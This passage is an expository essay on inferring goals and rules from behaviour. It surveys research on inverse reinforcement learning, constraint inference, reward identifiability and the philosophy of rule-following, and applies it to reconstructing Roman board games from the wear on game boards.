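Researchers have tried to improve on a single number for reliability by modelling the mistakes people are known to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is a constant. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 on day 30.

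In their main example, someone walks through a small town to find lunch. A naive person sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allows for such foresight can treat the detour as evidence of a weakness for donuts, whereas one who assumes people are rational apart from random errors would probably take it for a mistake.

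Evans and colleagues showed their program three walks by the same person, two of which ended at the donut shop and one at the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, while a version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the cafe, give or take 7 percentage points, which is compatible with an even split. Still, the result shows that many people do not assume that what someone chooses most often is what they value most. But the people were guessing too, so their agreement with the program does not prove that either was right.

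*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that matches board games more closely. Its agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited and variable budget, carries out what it has found, and then plans again. This lets an observer infer goals from failure. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors and wastes its only key on a door that brings it closer, because it did not look far enough ahead to see that it needed two more keys first. The method still infers that it wanted the blue gem. Archaeologists could likewise treat the search budget of Roman players as unknown, though more rulesets would then probably match the wear.

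Even a correct description of the mistake may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising and its later benefits are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

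It is unclear whether this person would do better to exercise or go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, behaviour of this kind does not contain enough information about the reward function to identify the optimal policy. Their result holds for every form of discounting except the standard one, in which each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion.

### Learning how people plan

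An observer can also learn the planner from data instead of listing biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person would do. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because someone who is consistently terrible at pursuing the opposite goal also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those.

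Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning. This was a limitation of the networks used in 2019 rather than of the approach itself, so better networks might reverse the result, but an extra assumption would still be needed.

The assumption that we know what people want in some tasks is more useful for archaeology, because the rules of several blocking games survive. Researchers could record people playing those games, learn a model of how they choose moves, and use it in place of alpha-beta search. They would still have to assume that Romans played roughly as people do now.

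### How wrong the player model can be

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared observers who knew what kind of irrationality an agent had with observers who always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a distant one, and the observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one.

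*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, when actions can vary continuously, there is always some possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but for whom the observer would infer a badly wrong reward function. The proof's example is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the observer happened to record.

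The encouraging result requires the probabilities of actions to respond smoothly to rewards. In particular, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never lead them to prefer vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*m*) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *m* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best one. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved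 steadily.

This is more reassuring for common actions than for rare ones. Suppose players on the two-route board have β = 1 and strongly dislike crossing the centre line (*c* = 10), but absent-mindedly cross it on one trip in a hundred. A finder who does not allow for lapses will estimate *c* at about 5.6, and would get the same estimate if *c* were really 20. Being wrong about 1% of trips can therefore make the inferred cost wrong by any amount. The formula allows this because *m* is close to zero when players almost never take an option. On a worn board, a small mistake about the players matters most for the lines with hardly any wear.

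Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true reward function if the model of the person were correct, so their guarantee does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Skalse and Abate (2024) treat both problems together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each standard model of behaviour, they derive exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from that model before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. They think it will never be realistic to remove all error from these models.

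Mistakes about what a person could have done can be especially harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) explains that an observer who is wrong about the available options may take someone's choice for the worst one possible, and so infer the opposite of what the person wants. In a board game, the equivalent mistake would be about which moves are legal.

### What a second player changes

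Most of this research concerns one person acting alone. In a game, the best move depends on what the opponent will do, so a move can't be called optimal without specifying how the opponent plays. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, assumed minimax play, in which each side prepares for the other's best reply and one side's gain is the other's loss. Alpha-beta search makes the same assumption. When Lin and colleagues tried to infer rewards in a simplified game of soccer, the quality of the answer depended heavily on their prior. Their expectations about how rewards in different situations vary together mattered more than their guesses at the average values.

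Watching two players who respond well to each other can reveal little about the options they never take. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare. Suppose both always hunt the stag, and neither would do better by switching alone (a Nash equilibrium). Their behaviour shows that each prefers the stag while the other is hunting it, but not how they would fare if both hunted hares, which might be nearly as good or far worse. Similarly, two strong players may never enter one corner of a board because each knows how the other would respond, but the wear on the board cannot show what that response would have been.

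Noisy players are more informative because they occasionally try every action. Researchers describe them with a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player is noisily rational and responds to the other's actual, imperfect play. Freihaut and Ramponi show that even then, an observer can generally recover only the average reward for each action across the opponent's choices. If two players simultaneously choose among five actions each, there are 25 combinations with their own payoffs, but only eight independent frequencies to infer them from. The rewards can be identified, except for an added constant, if the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and each player's action contributes separately to the payoff. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives further identification conditions for noisy play in zero-sum games, along with confidence sets for the payoffs.

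Blocking games avoid part of this difficulty because only one player chooses a move at a time. An observer with a record of the moves could study one player at a time and treat the opponent as part of the environment. This is impossible with a worn board because the wear from both players is mixed together.

The players may also not both be trying to win. A parent who lets a child escape being blocked looks like a weak player to anyone who assumes that both want to win. This is the trade-off between skill and preference again, and resolving it requires knowing something about the players' relationship.

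Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied how people use knowledge of a relationship to infer what others want. In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about two characters, for example a pair who share a burrito by taking bites directly from it. Participants inferred a stronger desire for the burrito when the pair had a formal relationship than when they were intimate. In the researchers' model, discomfort counts against an action, as effort usually does, and it falls as intimacy rises. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99, while a version without the relationship could not reproduce the effect.

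These experiments measured what readers believed about fictional characters, so they do not show that such inferences are correct. They do show in detail the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have. The model also treats each pair as a single planner with common goals, which suits a shared lunch better than a contest. A model of a parent and child playing a board game would need two planners and some measure of how much the parent would dislike winning.

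## Forbidden or merely unwise: telling rules from goals

The centre line of the Heerlen stone shows very little wear. The rules may have forbidden moves along it, or they may have allowed these moves but players avoided them because they tended to lose the game or because people disliked them for reasons unrelated to winning. A line can also stay unworn because play never gets near it, like the vase in the part of the room where Alice had no reason to walk. Crist and colleagues' criteria cannot separate these explanations, because a ruleset that banned moves along the centre line would automatically meet their limit on its use.

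### Bans and costs on the two-route board

A player who always takes the best option goes round the edge whenever *c* is above 1, whether it is 1.01 or 500. If the rules forbid the centre line, the player also goes round, because the only alternative is staying put. In all three cases the edge lines wear and the centre line stays unworn, however many trips the player makes.

Jeon and colleagues point out that a perfect chooser's behaviour shows only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other option available. If crossing the centre was legal, a trip round the edge shows that *c* is at least 1. If crossing was illegal, the same trip shows only that going round was at least as good as staying put. That doesn't constrain *c*, because the players might have liked the centre and avoided it only because of the rule.

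Noisily rational players eventually cross a line that is merely unwise to cross, but this can take a very large number of trips. The table assumes β = 1.

| Extra cost of the centre line, *c* | Share of trips that cross it | Chance of no crossing in 100 trips | Chance of no crossing in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 5 | 1.8% | 16% | Practically none |
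| 10 | 0.012% | 99% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.0000006% | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Ban | 0 | 100% | 100% |

After 10,000 trips without a crossing, the finder can rule out a disadvantage of 5 for crossing the line, but not one of 10. With a disadvantage of 20, the line is almost as certain to stay unworn as it is under a ban. More trips let the finder rule out larger disadvantages, but never every possible one.

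Even wear on the centre line doesn't rule out a ban on crossing it, because people break rules, children may not know them, and someone may have used the board for another game. A ban that players break on one trip in ten leaves the same wear as a legal move with a penalty of 3.2.

A ban is hard to distinguish from a very large penalty, but the difference matters when circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes, worth 10 and 9, where an expert always takes the one worth 9. Either the better route is forbidden or it carries a hidden penalty of a little over 1, say 1.5. Suppose the expert's usual route drops in value to 8. An expert who faces a ban still takes it, but one who faces the penalty switches, because the other route is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Likewise, a player about to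 be blocked would want to know whether the centre line is a last resort or forbidden.

### Inferring what is forbidden

Inverse constraint learning is similar to IRL but infers prohibitions instead of rewards. The investigator treats the reward function as known and looks for rewarding actions that people could have taken but did not.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a noisily rational person choosing between paths. A ban makes some paths impossible, so their probability passes to the remaining paths. The ban that best explains the behaviour is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the person did.

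Inferring a ban depends almost entirely on knowing what the players wanted. On the two-route board, suppose the finder knows that players do not mind the centre (*c* = 0) and that β = 1. Without a ban, they would cross on 73% of trips, and the probability that they would go round the edge 100 times in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. With a ban, it would be 1. But if the finder knew that *c* was 10, the probability would be 99% even without a ban, so there would be hardly any reason to infer one.

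A set of rules that forbids everything nobody did would always fit the behaviour best. To avoid overly broad rules, Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little.

The researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into squares one foot across. They had already used recordings of people walking through the same space without the obstacle to estimate how strongly walkers prefer short paths. The method correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as blocked, but those were enough to explain why people avoided the rest. It also wrongly marked three free squares.

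The recordings without the obstacle were essential, because they showed what people do when nothing stops them. An archaeologist would need something similar, such as a board the same players used without the rule. The method also requires that nobody in the data breaks the rule, so a single cheat or careless move could hide it.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated agents travelling from the bottom-left corner of a 9-by-9 grid to the bottom-right. One of the forbidden actions was a diagonal step up and to the left. With 100 recorded paths, the method found other prohibitions but missed this one, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway. More care with the data would not remove this limit, since a rule against something nobody wants to do has almost no effect on behaviour.

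Even when a prohibition affects behaviour, it may forbid less than the behaviour suggests. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver also has to avoid every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. The paper proves that forbidding the crash and forbidding all of these situations allow exactly the same behaviour, so safe driving cannot show which rule the driver is following. A driver who never crashes has never been in a situation where a crash was inevitable, and a driver who avoids all such situations never crashes, because the crash itself is one of them.

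They confirmed this with simulated cars driving round a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The inferred forbidden region was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one, although the obstacle was the same. If an engineer gave the sluggish car's region to the agile car as a rule, the agile car would avoid places where it was safe.

Something similar can happen in a blocking game. Suppose the rules forbid a player's only piece to move backwards or to enter a certain corner. If the piece stops at the point just before the corner, it has no legal move left and the player loses. Good players therefore avoid that point as well as the corner. The line into the corner stays unworn because moving along it was illegal, and the line into the point before it stays unworn because moving along it was a blunder.

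### When the goals are unknown too

Researchers still usually assume that they know the reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) treats rewards as observable and constraints as unknown. So does the main method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026). This method makes small random changes to an expert's actions in a simulation and keeps the changes that would have earned more reward. If the expert is optimal, any such change must break a rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have made it.

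In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the inferred forbidden region matched the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Their method scored 0.707 on average, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the true reward with a learned approximation. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to stay out of a forbidden area, violations rose from about 54 to about 134 steps per 1,000. They fell to about 51 when the researchers also trained the approximation to match how the true reward changes from point to point. The researchers trained both approximations on the true reward, so the test shows how much small errors matter, not what happens when nobody knows the reward.

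When rewards and constraints are both unknown, infinitely many combinations of them can explain the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues note. An unworn centre line on the two-route board is consistent with a ban and any value of *c*, or with no ban and any *c* above 1. Some researchers get a single answer by assuming that rewards and constraints are both weighted sums of features they have chosen, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the features.

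*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers limits from the behaviour of several people who obey the same limits but have different goals, such as drivers heading for different places. Each limit caps an average, for example how often a driver comes too close to another car. If two ways of driving both stay under the cap, any mixture of them does too. Mixtures of the observed behaviours are therefore certain to be safe, even if nobody knows where the drivers were going or how well they drove.

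Behaviour outside this set is not necessarily forbidden, but nobody can be sure that it is allowed. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any such behaviour, some combination of goals and limits would explain what all the drivers did and also forbid that behaviour. A cautious designer of self-driving cars can treat everything uncertain as forbidden, but a historian who did the same with a worn board would count every move that nobody happened to make as against the rules.

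The safe set grows with more drivers and more varied goals, and under further assumptions it eventually contains the best permitted behaviour for every goal that might come up. The two sides in many blocking games have different goals, but they often obey different rules too (the hounds in haretavl cannot move backwards, for example), so a line worn by one side's pieces may have been forbidden to the other's.

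### Shared rules and shared tastes

Watching several people can help distinguish a rule from a personal dislike. Suppose the finder of the two-route board initially puts the probability of a ban at 10%. The finder assumes that players always take their best option and that, without a ban, each has an independent 50% chance of disliking the centre enough never to cross it. If one player makes a thousand trips round the edge, the probability of a ban rises only to 18%. If ten players all avoid the centre, it rises to 99%, because ten players are unlikely to all dislike the centre that much by chance.

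This calculation depends on how many people played, which the wear doesn't show. It also assumes that their reasons were independent. That may be reasonable for tastes in food, but players of one game mostly want to win, so if crossing the centre is a blunder, all ten will avoid it even if no rule forbids it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that reason about norms in roughly this way. Each agent assumes that most of the others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires. It infers the norms, which can be prohibitions or obligations, from how others comply with and violate them. A newcomer can learn an existing group's norms, and agents that start with different beliefs about the norms can come to agree.

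The inference depends heavily on the assumption that shared norms exist. An agent that expects norms will sometimes mistake a common taste for one. If enough agents make the same mistake and obey the supposed norm, newcomers will have even more reason to believe in it, and at some point it is hard to say why it is not a norm.

### Habits and social rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of the difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Many people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday evenings, and the men may all take off their hats in church. Both are regular patterns of behaviour, but nobody objects when someone stays at home on a Saturday. A man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism, which people generally think his behaviour justifies. Hart added that a rule exists only if at least some members of the group regard the pattern as a standard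 for everyone, including themselves.

In Hart's chess example, players move the queen in similar ways, which an outsider could record without knowing anything about their attitudes. The players also think that this is how one ought to move it, and they show this when they criticise others and accept criticism themselves. Hart also imagined an observer of traffic lights who treats a red light only as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. The observer would predict well but would miss that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

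An archaeologist with a worn board is in a worse position than Hart's observer, who could at least see angry drivers, because criticism doesn't wear down limestone. If a player makes an illegal move and the opponent insists on taking it back, the counter slides along the line twice, so the move leaves more wear than it would have if nobody had objected.

Inverse constraint learning does not distinguish rules from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry put a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit in the same category as one that cannot accelerate faster because of its engine. This is sensible for predicting traffic, but in a game it would treat a line closed by the rules and a line too rough to slide a counter along as the same kind of constraint.

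Even someone who can watch the players may wait a long time to see a rule enforced, because nobody has a reason to object when players follow the rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike, say, a rule against violence. They argue that silly rules give people more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules at all, which is useful to anyone who relies on the important ones.

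In earlier simulations, silly rules made a group's system of rules more robust and more adaptable after a shock to people's confidence in it, as long as following the silly rules was not too burdensome. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), which notes this condition, extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. It reports that silly rules make these agents better at learning to enforce rules and comply with them.

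Most rules of a board game are silly in this sense. If a counter crosses the centre line, the only harm is that the other player complains, so such a rule is hard to guess by asking what good it would do. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of how language models pick up norms, uses this difficulty to make a fair test. The models have to infer 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, from how a simulated community interacts. Because the norms are unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that follows one has probably learned it from the community. Archaeologists have no community to watch, so they have to rely on games they already know.

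### Plus and quus

Even a complete record of play, including every complaint, would leave a philosophical puzzle about which rule the players were following. Saul Kripke described this puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person had always used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If the person meant quus, the right answer was 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions.

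The person might protest that they had learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic replies that "count" could have had a similarly odd meaning, which agrees with ordinary counting only for the heaps the person has dealt with so far. Likewise, any finite number of games that fit one ruleset also fit another with an extra clause for a position that has never come up.

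Kripke's sceptic allows us to know everything a person has ever done or thought, and claims that there is still no fact about which rule they were following. This differs from a shortage of data, where there is a fact that the observer has not yet discovered. It also differs from the identification problems that Koopmans described, because an unlimited record of sums would distinguish plus from quus, which give different answers to 68 + 57. But nobody does an unlimited number of sums, and for any finite number the sceptic can invent a function that differs from addition only on sums the person has not done.

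Kripke has two objections to the idea that the person meant plus because they were disposed to say 125 if asked. People's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and we can only call an answer a mistake if we already know which rule the person meant to follow. The second objection closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's goals from their errors.

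Another reply is that plus is the simpler hypothesis, since quus is a contrived function. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but cannot create the fact if there is none. The philosopher David Lewis offered a stronger version of this reply. He argued that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and that this helps determine what people mean, so the person means plus partly because plus is the more natural candidate. Philosophers who doubt that naturalness is objective will not find this convincing.

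Kripke's own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that no fact about a person in isolation makes it true that they mean plus. We, as a community, say that they do when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when their answers differ. Critics such as Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and John McDowell replied that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein. They argued that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that following a rule always requires interpreting it. A trained player normally sees that a move is illegal without choosing between readings of the rulebook.

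Historians can usually accept the appeal to simplicity, because they want to know how people played rather than what makes it true that someone follows a rule. But the puzzle still applies to positions that never came up. Although it seems absurd to say that there was no fact about 68 + 57 until someone worked it out, people who had never seen a certain position in a folk game could have had no rule for it until it arose and they settled on one.

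### Rules that players agree as they go

Tsilogiannis, Konstantakis and Vosinakis (2026), in *Experimental interpretation of ancient games through playtesting*, complain that reconstructions tend to treat rules as fixed historical data. They describe rules as agreements that players negotiate, teach and change. To see how this happens, they made clay boards and pieces based on finds of latrunculi, the Roman war game, and asked three groups of four people to invent rules for them. After each session some players swapped places, so someone who knew a game had to teach it to someone who did not.

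Two design students found the equipment before the study officially began and started to play. Soon they had, in their own words, "changed the rules five times". After about seven minutes, an argument over an unclear rule led to playful accusations of cheating. They then agreed on their first explicit rule, that two pieces together can capture one. This resembles what Hart described, except that the criticism came before the rule was clear and helped to produce it.

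A later group of players added diagonal captures to avoid stalemates and decided that a player who ran out of moves or of pieces to place would lose. Diagonal captures might change the wear by sending pieces along different lines, but the new losing condition could easily leave it much the same.

The players also passed on mannerisms that were not rules. One of them taught a newcomer how to put pieces down and what to do with captured ones, and these habits survived to the fourth version of the game. Mannerisms and rules would wear a board in the same way, and even someone watching the game may be unable to tell them apart until they do something differently and see whether anyone minds.

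The researchers asked participants, mostly design students, to invent a game in an afternoon, so it is not surprising that the rules kept changing. We can't infer from this how often Roman players changed theirs. Haretavl boards from several countries and centuries suggest that some games settle into a stable form. Even in the experiment, much of a game's core could survive from one pair of players to the next while the details changed. Historians may therefore have a better chance of recovering what the versions of a game had in common than the complete rules of any one version.

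If the rules varied, assuming a single ruleset can lead a finder to infer a preference that nobody had. Suppose ten households share the two-route board and use it equally often. Nobody minds the centre line (*c* = 0) and everybody plays perfectly, but nine households forbid crossing it. One trip in ten then goes through the centre. A finder who assumes one set of rules and β = 1 will conclude that crossing was legal for everyone and that the players disliked it by 3.2 points.

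## What a complete record of behaviour leaves open, and what further evidence settles

Suppose someone had filmed every turn ever taken on the two-route board, including turns when the player left the piece in place, and also knew the players' β exactly. They would know who made each trip and in what order, without having to infer anything from wear. They still couldn't fully determine what the players wanted, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same play.

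### Different rewards, identical play

In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. The player then gains nothing from any option, so every move is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that further observations never rule this out if the observer assumes only that the agent acts optimally. No method can reliably identify an agent that wants nothing, because such an agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. A method that classified this behaviour as goalless would be wrong about the agent with the goal. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only with agents that want something.

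This problem doesn't arise if the players are noisily rational and β is known. Players who gained nothing from any option would cross the centre, go round the edge and stay put equally often, so a film with nine edge trips for every centre trip rules out that explanation.

A perfect player would make the same moves if every reward were multiplied by the same positive number, for example if the prizes were in dollars instead of cents. If we know a noisily rational player's β, however, we can infer the scale of the rewards from its moves. Doubling every value on the two-route board would raise the ratio of edge trips to centre trips from 9:1 to 81:1. An imperfect player is therefore more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses. We lose this advantage when β is unknown, because doubling the values and halving β would leave the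 ratio at 9:1.

Amin and Singh also treat adding the same reward to every step as harmless. This is true in their setting, because the agent acts forever and collects the same extra whatever it does. But trips on the two-route board differ in length, so one extra point per line would add 2 points to the edge route, 1 to the centre route and nothing to staying put. Players would then take the edge route more often.

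A less obvious change, which researchers call potential shaping, leaves even noisily rational play exactly as it was. Give every position a number Φ, its potential. Each step then earns the potential of the position it reaches and pays back the potential of the position it leaves:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for a step from position s to position s′, R′ is the new reward, and γ is the discount factor. On the two-route board, let γ = 1, and let Φ be 3 at the midpoint of the edge route, where its two lines meet, and 0 at the start and the goal.

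| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Midpoint to goal | 10 − 1 = 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Whole edge route | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The midpoint now looks like a scoring square, and someone who saw only the new rewards would think players were pleased to reach it. With a potential of −5 instead, the two steps would be worth −6 and 14, and the midpoint would look like a danger to get past. The edge route is worth 8 in every version and the centre route is still worth 9 − *c*, so the players make the same choices. From the film we can work out what each route is worth to them, but not how the 8 points divide between the two edge lines.

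This works on a board of any size, because players give back on leaving a position whatever they earned on entering it. If players could instead keep 3 points from a square on the edge route, that route would be worth 11, and players with β = 1 and *c* = 3.2 would cross the centre on about one trip in 180 instead of one in ten.

How a trip ends also matters. If a player could abandon a piece at the midpoint, the player would have to give back the 3 points at that moment, or stopping there would score 3 points too many. Skalse and colleagues ensure this by requiring the potential to be zero wherever play ends.

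### How much ambiguity remains

Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which changes to the rewards cannot be detected from complete knowledge of the policy. For a perfect player, these are all the changes that keep the same moves optimal in every position. A change qualifies if and only if each position can be assigned a new value that the optimal moves, and no others, achieve. Rescaling and shaping qualify, as do many other changes. On the two-route board, *c* can be anything above 1. The theorem assumes that the player makes each optimal move at least some of the time. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because every move would then be optimal and the player would sometimes make each of them.

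For a noisily rational player with a known β, only two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a player can end a turn by tossing a coin to decide whether the piece lands on a marked square or the plain square beside it. The marked square may be worth 4 and the plain one 0, or the reverse, or both may be worth 2. The toss is worth 2 on average in all three cases, so the player chooses it equally often.

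Cao and colleagues explain the size of the gap by counting. If a game has *n* positions with *k* moves in each, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the moves in each position add up to 1. This leaves *n* numbers free, one for each position. They also prove that whatever values an observer assigns to the positions, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. Behaviour therefore shows which moves are better from a position, but not how good the position itself is.

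Even a complete film covers only the positions that arose. This matters little for noisily rational players, who eventually reach every position they can. Perfect players avoid many positions, and from the film we can infer only that the rewards there are not high enough for a perfect player to have gone to collect them.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Many uses of a reward function don't require knowing all of it. Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity as harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand.

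A playable reconstruction meets this condition. A museum could print instructions for the two-route board that give players either −1 and then 9 points along the edge, or 2 and then 6. Both versions total 8, so players who add up their points would play the same way under either, though visitors might find the second more encouraging.

Whether a historical claim meets the condition depends on how much it asserts. All nine configurations that matched the Heerlen stone are blocking games, so we can claim that people played a blocking game without knowing which configuration is right. The claim that four pieces played against two is less secure, because it is true of only seven of them. Even a complete record of moves could not support the claim that players of the two-route board scored at the midpoint. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction in IRL. Wrong preferences that produce the right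 behaviour are good enough for imitating an agent, but not for understanding its motives.

A machine that has to act in a new setting needs the most evidence. Suppose it has learned a player's rewards as well as behaviour allows, and someone replaces the coin with one that puts the piece on the marked square nine times in ten. If the marked square is worth 4 and the plain one 0, a toss is now worth 3.6. If the values are the other way round, it is worth 0.4. Both sets of values fitted the old behaviour exactly, so the machine cannot determine which is right.

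Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards we assign to the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new setting and also fits everything the agent did in the old one. This kind of ambiguity arises only if the reward for an action can vary with its outcome. If rewards depend only on the position and the move, there is no way to shift them between outcomes.

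Potential shaping is less of a problem here, because it preserves the optimal moves when the board changes, provided the discount factor and the treatment of endings stay the same. If the treatment of endings changes, the optimal moves can change too. Suppose someone closes the centre line and the second edge line, and lets a trip end at the midpoint without taking back the potential there. A machine with the shaped rewards would go to the midpoint to gain 2 points, while the player it is supposed to help would lose 1 point by going there and so would rather stay put.

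### Choosing when the candidates disagree

The condition that Skalse and colleagues use is either met or not, so even a tiny disagreement between candidates fails it, just as a disastrous one would. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the disagreement matters. They keep every reward function that fits the evidence and, for each decision under consideration, work out the loss if the least favourable of these were the true one. They then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. The larger this loss is, the less well the evidence suits the purpose. If it is too large, the investigator needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

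In one example, Alice drives along a three-lane road and passes balls, squares and triangles, which she values to different degrees. The program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using a total of six demonstrations and comparisons. The true answer is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit this evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The program reports the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. Picking one compatible reward function arbitrarily, as most methods do, could produce an error of 1.64.

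The range includes negative numbers, so the evidence does not even show which way of steering Alice prefers, and the program's answer is only a sensible hedge. When a program has to report a reward function, the safest choice may be one that does not fit the evidence, because it lies between others that do.

On the two-route board, suppose a machine has to choose for a player whose β is between 0.25 and 2, and the edge route is closed. The wear then implies that *c* is between 2.1 and 9.8, so crossing the centre is worth between −0.8 and 6.9 points more than staying put. The machine should cross, because it could lose at most 0.8 points by crossing but up to 6.9 by staying put. This reasoning works if crossing only loses the player points. If crossing might be banned, it works only once someone decides how many points to deduct for breaking a rule.

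Lazzati and Metelli assign no probabilities to the candidates, so the method guards against the worst case. If an investigator had good reason to think that β was close to 0.25, preparing for every value up to 2 would be too cautious, and crossing might be the wrong choice.

### What closing a route reveals

An observer can also learn more if the edge route is closed. A perfect player who has always gone round must now cross the centre or stay put. Crossing is worth 9 − *c*, so the player crosses if *c* is below 9 and otherwise stays. One turn is therefore enough to detect a moderate dislike of the centre. A player who stays may be obeying a ban or may dislike the centre by 9 or more. A larger prize would help to separate these cases. If arriving were worth 100, a player with *c* = 50 would cross, while one obeying a ban would still stay. But for any prize, a large enough *c* would look the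 same as a ban.

The three noisily rational players who left identical wear on the original board now behave differently.

| Reliability, β | Extra cost of the centre line, *c* | Value of crossing | Turns on which the player crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 99.7% |
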